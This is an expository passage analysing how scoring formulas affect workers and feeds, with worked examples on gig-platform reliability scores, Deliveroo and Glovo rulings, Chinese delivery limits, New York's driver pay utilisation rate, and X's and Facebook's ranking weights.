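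An optimiser can also improve the figures by wasting a driver's time. If the driver with the four-hour round in Plan P were sent on a three-hour detour, the shifts would be 7, 8, 8 and 8 hours. The gap would fall from 4 hours to 1, and the average distance from the mean would fall to 0.375 hours. The plan with the detour would beat all three plans on both measures, even though no parcel would arrive sooner and no other driver would go home earlier.

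Including wages in the score doesn't necessarily prevent this. At 25 euros per paid hour, the detour costs 75 euros and reduces the gap by three hours, so the optimiser will choose it over Plan P whenever the firm values an hour's reduction in the gap at more than 25 euros. Requiring every driver to take the shortest route through their stops would rule out the detour but not Plan R, because the optimiser can also lengthen shifts by giving drivers stops that are far apart.

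The cause is a property that Matl and colleagues call monotonicity. A monotonic measure never improves when one driver's workload rises and nobody else's falls. The longest shift has this property, and so does a stricter rule that compares the longest shifts, then the second longest if those are equal, and so on. The gap between the longest and shortest shifts, the average distance from the mean, the standard deviation and the Gini coefficient lack it. A reviewer can test any fairness term by adding an hour to the shortest shift, leaving the others unchanged, and checking whether the score improves.

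A monotonic measure isn't always the right one. If the firm pays by the hour, the driver with the four-hour shift in Plan P earns half as much as the others and may want a longer round. Longer hours mean more income for that driver but more fatigue for a colleague at the end of a ten-hour day. The firm has to decide whether it is trying to share out income or fatigue before it picks a formula, and it may need to count stops or heavy parcels as well as hours. It could also have the drivers take turns at Plan P's four rounds. Over four days each would work 28 hours and earn the same, compared with 34 hours each if they rotated through Plan R, but a fairness term calculated separately for each day would not take the rotation into account.

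## Scores and job allocation on gig platforms

On a gig platform, a low score can mean fewer hours or none, whereas a warehouse worker with a poor scanner record usually still has a shift the next day. Qinlei Wang's *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (2026) gives the example of Upwork, a freelance marketplace whose Job Success Score affects where people appear in clients' searches. A freelancer who stops getting invitations can't easily tell whether clients' tastes have changed, demand has fallen or the platform has ranked them lower.

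If a food-delivery rider logs in at 8.12 p.m. for a session that began at 8, the platform may count the session as worked or missed, depending on how it defines attendance. It combines such counts into a score, which it uses to decide who may choose shifts first. Riders and drivers adjust to whatever the platform counts. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), which draws on research in a dozen countries, reports that drivers accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings.

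### Deliveroo's reliability score

Until November 2020, Deliveroo's riders in Italy could book the following week's sessions every Monday, and riders with better scores could book earlier. The labour court in Bologna described the system in its ruling of 31 December 2020 (Tribunale di Bologna, *Ordinanza*, 2021).

| Booking opened | Riders admitted | Hours a rider could typically book |
|---|---|---|
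| 11 a.m. | The top 15% | Up to 40 |
| 3 p.m. | The next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 5 p.m. | Everyone else | 1 or 2, sometimes none |

The hours are the estimates of one rider, who had been in all three groups and testified for the unions that brought the case.

Two scores determined a rider's group. The reliability score depended on how many booked sessions the rider missed. Logging in more than 15 minutes late counted as missing the session, even if the rider worked the rest of it. The participation score counted how often the rider was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday. Both scores covered the rider's last 14 days of work. Because each group held a fixed percentage of the city's riders, riders could not all improve their access by behaving better. In a city with 200 riders, 120 would book last however reliable they were.

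A small change in score could greatly affect a rider's hours. The same witness said that cancelling weekend sessions late had cut his reliability from 86% to 81%, which moved him from the second group to the third. By his estimates, a rider who made that move would usually lose at least 11 hours a week.

Three local unions argued that the scores punished riders for striking. A striking rider who stayed at home missed the session, and could also lose participation if the strike fell on a weekend evening. Deliveroo replied that a striker could log in and deliver nothing. But the app accepted log-ins only from inside the delivery zone. The judge pointed out that strikers would therefore have to turn up for work, as would riders who were ill or looking after a sick child.

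Deliveroo also said that riders could cancel at any time before a session without affecting their scores. But according to its own website, if a rider cancelled less than 24 hours ahead, that day still counted among the 14 used for the scores and might lower them. For example, a cancelled Saturday could count as a day with no peak hours and displace an earlier Saturday that the rider had worked. The company's witness conceded that a late cancellation could reduce participation, though he thought this rare. Deliveroo never showed the court how it calculated the scores, which the judge held was its responsibility. Cancelling earlier would not have helped strikers, because Deliveroo could then have replaced them.

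The judge found indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Italian law protects people from discrimination over their beliefs, and the court counted union activity as a belief. Deliveroo treated a rider who missed a session on a whim the same as one who was striking, ill, disabled or caring for a sick child. The company acknowledged that it did not know riders' reasons and did not want to know them.

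However, Deliveroo's staff did consider the reason for an absence in two situations: when an accident kept a rider from working consecutive shifts, and when the website crashed. They then used a program that simulated attendance or removed the missed session from the calculation. The judge concluded that the company could excuse absences and had deliberately chosen not to excuse others. A reviewer should therefore ask for the list of exceptions as well as the formula.

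Correcting the data would not settle how a reliability score should treat absences. Suppose the score is the share of booked sessions that a rider attends, and two riders each miss three out of 20, one because of a fever and the other to watch football. Both score 85%, and all the records are correct. Recording the reasons would distinguish the two riders, but somebody would still have to decide which reasons excuse an absence.

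Deliveroo had already abandoned the system during the case, so the court ordered it to publish the ruling and pay the unions 50,000 euros. The company later said the judgment concerned a "historic optional booking model", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*. Riders could log in without booking, but only if a session still had room, and the judge thought bookings could fill most sessions. The unions did not have to identify anyone who had lost work, so the ruling establishes that strikers could lose work under the rule, but not how many hours they lost.

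### What platforms gain from simple rules

Platforms have good reasons to care about reliability. When a rider doesn't turn up, customers wait longer, the remaining riders may have to cover more ground, and a colleague who might have wanted the session has missed out on it. Deliveroo argued that its system helped riders as a whole because others could take cancelled sessions, and the judge did not object to rewarding early cancellation. Lateness may also reduce a platform's future orders. *Faster deliveries and smarter order assignments for an on-demand meal delivery platform* (Mao et al., 2025) studies how early and late deliveries affect whether customers of a Chinese platform order again.

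Simple rules are also predictable. A rider who knows about the 15-minute limit can plan around it without wondering whether a manager will be sympathetic. If the platform considers reasons, somebody has to judge them, sick riders may have to hand over medical details, and riders who lie convincingly may do better than honest ones. When early booking is limited to 15% of riders, excusing one person can push another out of the top group.

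These arguments support having a reliability score, and perhaps asking for evidence when somebody claims an exception. They don't show that illness should count as unreliability. Deliveroo could have removed sessions missed because of illness from the calculation, as it already did after a crash.

Glovo, a rival platform, let riders cancel up to a minute before a slot without penalty but required them to check in within ten minutes of the start. A rider who logged in 12 minutes late therefore counted as present under Deliveroo's definition but as a no-show under Glovo's.

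### Glovo's excellence score

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice fined Foodinho, the company that runs Glovo in Italy. In June 2021 it fined the company 2.6 million euros and told it to check that its booking and job-assignment algorithms did not discriminate, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021).

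The authority investigated again after a rider died following a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022. A Foodinho employee had disabled the rider's account, and the system automatically sent him a message about the deactivation, which the company described as a mistake. The resulting decision, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), sets out the formula for riders' "excellence score", whose weights varied by city.

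| Component | What it measured | Weight in Florence |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Orders delivered | 45% |
| Customer rating | Feedback from customers | 33% |
| High-demand slots | Share of the six busiest hours of the week that the rider worked | 17% |
| No-shows | Booked slots for which the rider didn't check in | 5% |

The score covered a rider's last 28 days on the platform and gave recent days more weight. Foodinho scaled each component from 0 to 5, giving the lowest-scoring rider in the city 0 and the highest 5. If customer ratings in Florence run from 4 to 5, a rider who slips from 5 to 4.5 loses 2.5 points on this scale, which takes about 0.83 off the overall score. Having the worst no-show record in the city takes off at most 0.25. If ratings run from 3 to 5 instead, the same slip takes off only 0.41. (These figures leave out the extra weight on recent days and a final rescaling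 of the total.) The penalty for the same feedback can therefore double because other riders' ratings are closer together.

Contribution, the part of the score with the largest weight, rewards volume, so a parent who can ride only two evenings a week will score badly on it even if every delivery is perfect. It may also penalise riders who turn down jobs, although Italian law forbids platforms to reduce someone's work opportunities for that reason. Foodinho said that reassigning an order to another rider did not affect the first rider's score, but someone who turns down orders may well complete fewer and so get a lower mark for contribution.

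Inspectors also found settings that the company struggled to explain. The app's data included a "rating" of 4.5 for every rider. Foodinho first said it did not know what this meant, then traced it to an old version of the app. The system also generated a rating from customer feedback for Italian riders, although that rating belonged to a business model Glovo did not use in Italy. The possible reasons for blocking an account included "bad rating" and "many reassignments", which came with the parent company's standard software. Foodinho said it used neither in Italy. An inventory based on the managers' own account would probably have missed all of these settings.

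Foodinho argued that its staff supervised the scoring in a meaningful way, for example by adding places to a time slot by hand. The authority fined it 5 million euros, treating as an aggravating factor that the company had changed nothing significant since the 2021 decision, which Foodinho was still contesting in court. The orders that bear most directly on the scores required the company to:

- give riders a way to reach a human being and contest automated decisions, with trained staff who could overrule the system;
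- check regularly that the results were accurate;
- guard against improper or discriminatory use of customer feedback, and check again whenever it changed how feedback entered the score;
- obey the ban on reducing work for riders who decline jobs.

The authority later extended the company's 60-day deadline for complying to 150 days, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. None of the orders set a weight, so Foodinho still had to decide how much a delivered order should count against a customer's complaint. (The EU's Platform Work Directive and a 2026 International Labour Organization convention also address automated management.)

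### Delivery limits in China

A platform can use riders' past behaviour to decide how fast they should work. In China, the average delivery took ten minutes less in 2019 than three years earlier, according to Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020). In *外賣騎手血汗生涯突顯市場失靈*, 黃 (2020), an accounting professor in Hong Kong, attributed the shorter time limits partly to the growing number of riders, but mainly to machine-learning systems that gradually removed any spare time.

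Riders can shorten their own time limits by breaking traffic rules. Suppose a trip takes 36 minutes when riders obey the rules, and the platform sets each new limit at the average of recent trips. If half the riders save five minutes by riding against the traffic, the average falls to 33.5 minutes and so does the limit. Riders who obey the rules are now late. Once they copy their colleagues, the limit falls to 31 minutes. Every recorded time is accurate, but the platform treats times that riders achieved by breaking the law as proof of what is feasible.

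The saving in this example comes from a Shanghai rider who told the magazine Renwu that he rode against the traffic on almost every order. Another rider estimated that he would complete half as many orders a day if he followed the rules. Renwu published its six-month investigation in September 2020, and Chuang published an English version as *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020). The investigation reported that late deliveries led to bad reviews and lower pay. A researcher told the magazine that shorter delivery time limits were certainly the main reason for the rise in accidents. Renwu supported this with police figures, such as one rider killed or injured every two and a half days in Shanghai in early 2017. The figures show that the work was dangerous, but not how much of the danger came from the time limits, since the number of riders was also growing.

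The companies eased their deadlines within days, Caixin reported in *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020). In July 2021, seven government agencies issued guidance telling platforms to relax delivery times and not to assess riders by the strictest setting their algorithms could produce. The newsletter Pekingnology translated the guidance and linked it to a sharp fall in the share price of Meituan, the largest delivery platform. That September, Meituan published details of how it set delivery times, according to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021).

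A ban on the strictest setting helps riders straight away, but may not stop limits from shrinking. In the example above, the platform was already using an average, and the limit still fell by five minutes. To prevent this, the platform could exclude illegally fast trips, or set no limit below the time a rider needs at a legal speed.

Chinese official guidance on rest and pay for platform workers, *新就业形态劳动者休息和劳动报酬权益保障指引*, also defines working time as the time a worker spends on orders plus an allowance for necessary waiting, preparation and physical needs. Time when orders overlap counts once, so a rider who carries one order from 12:00 to 12:40 and another from 12:20 to 1:00 has worked for 60 minutes, not 80. A rider who is online for ten hours, spends six of them on orders and gets a half-hour allowance has worked for six and a half hours. The company has to negotiate the size of the allowance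 with a union or workers' representatives. When a worker reaches the agreed maximum hours, the platform must stop sending orders for a while.

In September 2025, China's market regulator asked for comments on draft rules covering delivery platforms' fees, promotions and treatment of riders (Fan, 2025, *Food delivery platforms set for healthier growth*).

### New York's utilisation rate

New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission sets the minimum that Uber and Lyft must pay drivers for each trip. Its formula, in force since 2019, makes up for the time drivers spend waiting or travelling to a pick-up. It does this with the utilisation rate, the share of drivers' available time that they spend with a passenger. Until 2025 the formula was:

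minimum pay = (miles × rate per mile + minutes × rate per minute) / utilisation rate

The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) gives an example in which drivers log in for two million hours and carry passengers for one million. The utilisation rate is 50%, so a trip worth $20 for its miles and minutes pays $40.

The companies have to pay more per trip when drivers spend less of their time with passengers, so they have a reason to keep drivers busy. Economists who studied the plan in 2018 expected the companies to do this mainly by taking on fewer new drivers. Instead, Uber and Lyft kept recruiting, and in 2019 and 2024 they locked drivers out of their apps, sometimes in the middle of a shift.

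Lockouts raise the rate because a driver who can't accept trips no longer counts as "available". Suppose 1,000 drivers are logged in for ten hours each and spend a total of 5,200 hours with passengers. The rate is 5,200/10,000, or 52%. If the companies lock drivers out for 200 of the waiting hours, the rate rises to 5,200/9,800, or 53.1%. The drivers carry no more passengers, and those locked out may still be sitting in their cars.

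That small rise could save the companies a lot of money. If the industry's rate for a calendar year was at least 53%, the Commission used 58% in the following year's formula; otherwise it used the actual rate. The $20 trip would pay $38.46 at 52%, but only $34.48 at 53.1%, because the Commission would divide by 58%. Removing 2% of drivers' available hours would save the companies almost $4 on every such trip.

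The Commission had intended the gap between 53% and 58% to give the companies enough leeway to avoid lockouts. Its director of policy research acknowledged in a presentation, *High-Volume Minimum Driver Pay Proposed Rules* (Glynn, 2025), that the gap had lowered pay without preventing lockouts. The Commission's chair, David Do, testified that the main purpose of the 2024 lockouts was to inflate the rate artificially, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Driver lockouts and proposed rule changes* (2025).

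The Commission adopted new rules in June 2025, as reported in Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* (2025). It now divides the pay for minutes by 53.3% and the pay for miles by 68.5%, figures from the latest 12 months without lockouts. For most vehicles, the rate per mile before this adjustment is 85 cents. The Commission's minimum of $29.07 for a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes implies about 35 cents per minute. With the same base rates, the old and new ways of counting give these approximate results for a half-hour trip:

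| Distance | Everything divided by 58% | Miles by 68.5%, minutes by 53.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 miles | $22.60 | $23.50 |
| 7.5 miles | $29.20 | $29.10 |
| 20 miles | $47.50 | $44.60 |

For the Commission's sample trip, the new definition makes almost no difference, so the rise of about 5% since 2024 came from higher base rates. But the change favours drivers who make slow trips in traffic over those who make long, fast ones. The Commission made the change for accuracy, because estimates based on waiting time overstate the miles drivers cover without a passenger.

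The companies must now give drivers 72 hours' notice before locking them out for a day. Once a driver logs in, the company generally has to keep the app open to them for 16 hours. The Commission also stopped recalculating the utilisation rate automatically each year, so a lockout no longer lowers future pay by itself. That change also weakens the original incentive. If the companies recruit so many drivers that the actual rate falls to 45%, they can keep paying as if it were 53.3% until the Commission changes the rule. A driver's time-based pay per available hour would then be about 16% lower than the formula intends.

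Uber and Lyft argued that the new rules interfered with how they ran their businesses. Lyft also warned that higher pay and falling demand would leave too many drivers, raise fares and eventually reduce drivers' earnings. The Commission replied that it had heard such warnings for almost seven years without seeing enough evidence for them. Lyft's point about numbers still matters, because when there are more drivers than trips, some drivers will go without work. The Commission would rather the companies turned away new applicants than locked out people who had already bought or rented a car for the job. That protects existing drivers but disadvantages people who want to become drivers.

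New York has a separate minimum pay rule for app-based delivery workers. It has raised wages, but according to a city report cited in *'Really Precarious'* (Lebowitz, 2026), poor working conditions and account deactivations still leave workers unsafe and their income unstable.

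## Ranking weights in recommender systems

A social media recommender system, the software that picks posts for a feed, usually ranks them with a value model. This is a formula that combines predictions of what a user will do into one score. A learned model makes the predictions, but people at the company choose how much weight each predicted action gets, and those weights can determine whether a friend's photo appears above or below a stranger's insult.

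### From predictions to a feed

For each post, the system estimates the probability that a particular viewer will take each action. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, like the delivery firm's weighted sum of paid hours and late minutes.

X, formerly Twitter, published ranking weights in August 2026. The table below applies five of them to two invented posts, a garden photo from a neighbour the viewer follows and a political jibe from a stranger.

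| Predicted action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Jibe: probability | Jibe: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 6% | 0.0300 | 2% | 0.0100 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 0.0100 | 1.2% | 0.0600 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.05% | 0.0100 | 0.05% | 0.0100 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.0216 | 0.08% | −0.0346 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.0023 | 0.004% | −0.0094 |
| Total | | | **0.0261** | | **0.0361** |

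The viewer is three times as likely to like the photo as the jibe, but the jibe ranks higher because she is six times as likely to reply to it as to the photo. An angry reply adds as much to the jibe's score as a friendly one.

X then multiplies the total score of a stranger's post by 0.75, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code. This lowers the jibe's score to 0.0271, still just ahead of the photo's. With a reply weight of 4.8 instead of 5, the photo would have come first. X also reduces the score of each further post by the same author, multiplying it by 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ after k earlier posts, so a second post keeps 62.5% of its score and a third about 44%. If the stranger had a higher-scoring post in the ranking, the jibe would fall to 0.0169 and the photo would come first.

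Other ranking adjustments help different people. X can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around position 15 or 16, and it reorders posts to keep similar ones apart. If a post's negative terms outweigh its positive ones, X compresses its score into a narrow range just above zero, below the scores of all ordinary posts. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that filters also remove duplicates and posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted. Some safety labels hide a post from strangers but not from the author's followers. A reviewer who read only the weights would miss all of this, including the 25% discount that makes it harder for unknown authors to find readers.

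### Facebook's points for comments and anger

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people. In the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used leaked documents to report how Facebook scored these interactions. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a "significant" comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

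Facebook used comments as a proxy for friends talking to each other, but people also comment when they are arguing. Facebook's own researchers warned that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had shifted towards negative messages because those now reached more people.

Facebook's angry reaction has the best-documented history. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) cites a 2020 document that recorded 429 million angry reactions and 63 billion likes a week. At five points per angry reaction and one per like, angry reactions would have produced only about 3% as many points as likes. That total could be misleading because angry reactions were concentrated on particular posts. Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions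 were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

Facebook lowered the weight of the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. The company had therefore been accepting the harm for no measurable gain in activity. However, the angry reaction was rare, so this result doesn't show that Facebook could also have set the weight of comments to zero without reducing activity.

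### Three years of X's code

Twitter published part of its ranking code in March 2023. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an explainer built on that code, gives the documented weights as 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. An early reading quoted in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter’s open source algorithm* valued a reply at 27 reposts. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that Twitter updated the file listing the weights once soon after the release, which may explain the difference.

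Musk promised to keep X's public code current, but Social Media Today reports that this didn't happen. Amnesty International (2025) still used the code for a technical assessment, published that August as part of its work on the 2024 racist riots in Britain.

X released new code on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised an update every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). The code's introduction, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, describes the final score as a weighted combination of predictions, but the company left out the weights for security reasons. A release in May also lacked them. According to its introduction, X had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" (quoted in helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*), but the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found a weighted sum of 22 actions in the code, with weights for engineers to tune.

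One user, Zhu, tried to find out how much the code revealed without the real weights. In *I Ran X's Open-Source Algorithm and Found 7 Variables Creators Can Control*, Zhu ran the May version on 537,000 sports posts with demonstration weights and compared the ranking with a real feed. The rank correlation was −0.10 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order). The weights may not be the only reason for the mismatch, because the model also predicted almost the same low probabilities for every post.

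X finally published its production weights on 13 August 2026.

| Predicted action | 2023 documentation | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 (20 for original posts between people who follow each other) |
| Copied link | Not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | Part of a broader negative term | −43.2 |
| Block | Part of a broader negative term | −31.2 |
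| Mute | Part of a broader negative term | −58.8 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The prediction model changed between the two releases, and the frequency of reports may have changed too, so the last row does not establish that X came to care less about reports.

The August release also had gaps. *What’s missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the code, lists the live model's trained parameters, the instructions given to X's AI content classifiers and several cut-offs that X had replaced with the number 9.99. X's vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, said that people could run the ranker themselves, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Slashdot's readers replied that nobody outside could confirm that X runs the same code on its own servers. (The EU's Digital Services Act imposes separate transparency duties on large platforms.)

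### Why one report doesn't cancel 468 likes

On the day of the release, Malk wrote in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that one report could destroy a post. Others divided the size of the report weight, 234, by that of the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that a single report cancels 468 likes. Antipov reports that X added an explanation to the code the next day, saying that the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have taken it.

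The size of the weights makes sense only alongside base rates, meaning how often people take each action on average. X's note said that the average report probability is more than a thousand times lower than the average like probability. Suppose a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a thousandth of that, 0.002%, of reporting it. The two contributions are:

like: 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01

report: −234 × 0.00002 = −0.00468

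The risk of a report therefore cancels just under half of what the chance of a like adds. If the report weight were −0.5, the report term would be −0.00001, far too small to affect the order of the feed.

The figure of 468 concerns probabilities for one viewer. If the model predicts a 0.21% chance that she will report a post, the penalty offsets a like predicted with 100% probability. If the chance of a report is 1%, the penalty is 2.34 points, and the same like would recover only half a point.

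A report that somebody has already made affects ranking indirectly. The model learns from it as an example, which mainly changes what X recommends to people who behave similarly. Antipov adds that X uses a negative reaction for ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed, so a group that opens a link from a chat and reports the post together shouldn't have the same effect. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still influence moderation and other systems outside the formula.

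A reviewer should compare the importance of two actions by multiplying each action's weight by that action's base rate. Twitter's engineers used the same reasoning in 2023. According to the documentation quoted by *Engagement Weight Calculator*, they first chose weights that made each action contribute about equally to the average score, and later tuned them. A weight therefore combines a conversion factor, which the engineers can calculate from the logs, with a judgement about importance, as does the delivery firm's price for a late minute.

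Base rates also change. If X moved the like button and the average probability of a like fell from 2% to 1.5%, likes would lose a quarter of their influence even though nobody had changed the weight.

### What changed after X published the weights

X kept adjusting the formula. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread by the X user ThePeterMick, who reads each release with the help of Claude, lists five values for "not interested": −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The September and October changes are both increases of exactly 10% in magnitude, which suggests that someone chose round steps by hand rather than calculating the values from an equation.

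The thread describes the latest change as a larger penalty for posts that people don't want. The penalty has grown by 29% since August, but the weight on a like has grown by 42%, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty is now smaller relative to likes. One percentage point of "not interested" probability offset 86 points of like probability in August and 79 in December. The penalty has grown relative to copied links, whose weight stayed at 20. One point offset 2.2 points of copied-link probability in August and offsets 2.8 now.

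These changes are large enough to reorder the two posts in the earlier example, even though X's predictions about the viewer haven't changed. With the December weights for likes and "not interested", and the other weights as before, the photo scores 0.0323 and the jibe scores 0.0302, or 0.0227 after the discount for strangers, so the viewer now sees the photo first.

### Posts that fish for replies

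The Knight First Amendment Institute warned in 2023 that people could use published ranking code to game the system. Within hours of publication in August 2026, people began offering advice on how to do so. Malk told posters to stop chasing likes because a shared link counted 40 times as much as a like, and Social Media Today concluded that the best way to reach more people was to get users to re-share links.

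X wanted copied links to indicate that a post was good enough to pass on, but posters can also get them by asking, and this can raise a post's score even though the formula uses predictions. Suppose an ordinary post has a 0.05% chance of getting a viewer to copy its link, which is worth 0.01 points. If people respond to "copy this link and send it to a friend", the model's prediction for such posts will rise. At 0.5%, the term is worth 0.10 points, ten times as much as a 2% chance of a like at the August weight.

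X's countermeasure uses its AI system, Grok, to label posts that appear to push people to reply, share or click. X's description says that predicted replies "are not counted" for a post labelled as reply bait. If the jibe were labelled this way, it would lose 0.06 points, its total would fall below zero, and it would rank below every ordinary post. X added the labels on 19 November but left them switched off. In the December release, according to the thread, X looks up the labels of the top 200 candidates whenever it builds a feed. ThePeterMick thought it likely that the measure was live but couldn't confirm it, because the final switch isn't in the public code.

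The labels need their own feature definition. "Reply YES if you agree" is an easy case, but a nurse who asks how other hospitals arrange night shifts is also asking for replies, and she may need them more than someone who wants an audience. If Grok labels her post, X will rank it as if nobody wanted to reply.

X has also written, but not enabled, a 70% cut to strangers' posts that get more than seven reposts per hundred likes or unusually many link clicks. According to the thread, X calls this "negativity". A police appeal for a missing child might well get many reposts and few likes, since people hesitate to like bad news. Jacobs and Wallach's questions about whether a measure matches its name would be useful before X enables the cut.

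It is hard to say how much of the gaming came from publishing the weights, because nobody seems to have counted bait posts before and after 13 August. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July Grok was already removing accounts from X's creator payment programme for soliciting engagement. The sequence of events is consistent with the warning that disclosure invites gaming, but also with X continuing its earlier campaign. The only detail that suggests publication contributed is a check in the code for "copy link bait", which targets the action with the largest positive weight.

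Musk also announced a shift in signals in October, saying that X was building models to predict viewing time and completed reading more accurately, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Posters can't get a minute of reading just by asking for it, though padding a story might increase reading time. In the August code, each predicted second of viewing earned 0.004 points, so 125 predicted seconds counted as much as a like predicted with certainty.

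### Engagement and what users say they want

Several studies have compared what people engage with to what they say they want to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023 to each rate about ten posts that Twitter's algorithm had ranked highest for them and about ten of the latest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest posts. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's choices and 38% of the latest posts.

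Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, but they did not prefer its political posts. The researchers then re-ranked the posts by whether users said they wanted to see them. The new feed contained less anger and hostility, but it may have strengthened echo chambers, because users tended not to choose posts from the other political side.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study that surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. The researchers compared each person's answers with the posts in their "Following" feed, which comes from accounts they have chosen, and in their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into "For You". The researchers attribute this to people engaging with posts that anger them, which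 X treats as interest. 404 Media's *X’s algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) adds that Democrats got more such posts, for reasons that remain unclear. Some of the gap between the feeds may exist because people follow accounts they agree with.

A field experiment in *Nature* by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, summarised in Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), tested how X's feed affects its readers. In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and surveyed them before and after. They also collected the feeds' contents with a browser extension.

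Turning the algorithm on made people use X more, moved their policy priorities in a conservative direction and made them more likely to follow conservative activists. The algorithmic feed contained more posts from conservatives and activists and gave less prominence to traditional news outlets. Turning the algorithm off had little effect on people's views or on whom they followed. One likely reason is that their chronological feeds still showed posts from accounts they had followed because of the algorithm. If so, correcting a weight will not undo all of its effects.

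The experiment compared one whole system with another, so it can't show which weight mattered. It also took place three years before X published the weights in the table above.

### Asking people to build a better feed

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examines the same gap among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers recorded a gap if a participant engaged with low-quality news but gave that category no more than one coin.

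Twenty people with such a gap then built a feed for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, from a set of 15 posts. Their feeds put more trustworthy sources near the top than a feed ranked by total engagement did, and resembled that feed less than random orderings did. Participants kept a mix of political views, but the researchers had deliberately included posts from both sides, and people may be more broad-minded when choosing news for an imaginary stranger than for themselves. The result therefore doesn't settle the worry about echo chambers in the study by Milli and colleagues.

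The study can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who didn't have one. The participants' explanations are more useful. One participant had liked a single conspiracy post and then received many more.

A feed could also rank posts directly by users' values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model, GPT-4o, rates how strongly each post expresses the same 19 values, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by the weighted sum. If tradition has a weight of 1 and personal security 0.25, one point for tradition counts as much as four for security. This is still a value model with exchange rates, but the user sets the rates, and the terms measure the values a post expresses instead of clicks.

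In one experiment, 141 people saw pairs of feeds drawn from their own X timelines, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The rate ranged from 100% for the preservation of nature to 47.1% for "interpersonal conformity" (avoiding upsetting other people). In another experiment, 250 people had sliders for all 19 values, and their feeds became harder to recognise as they adjusted more values at once. The order of these feeds was almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06.

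Recognising a feed is a modest test, because a person can correctly identify the feed about nature without enjoying it or wanting to return to it. X's engagement ranking had also already selected the posts that the researchers reordered. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues leave open how far users, communities or companies should control the weights.

### The defence of engagement signals

Engagement signals are plentiful. Facebook's users were producing 63 billion likes a week in 2020, whereas a survey could ask people about only a tiny fraction of the posts they see. Without behavioural data, a system would struggle to distinguish a new user who loves chess from one who loves cricket.

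Behaviour can also be more informative than an answer to a questionnaire. A respondent can allot five coins to investigative journalism without giving anything up, and then never read any. Spending ten minutes on an article takes time the reader could have spent on something else, so users can't easily flatter themselves through engagement. Posters can still provoke engagement, for example with reply bait, which X has labels for.

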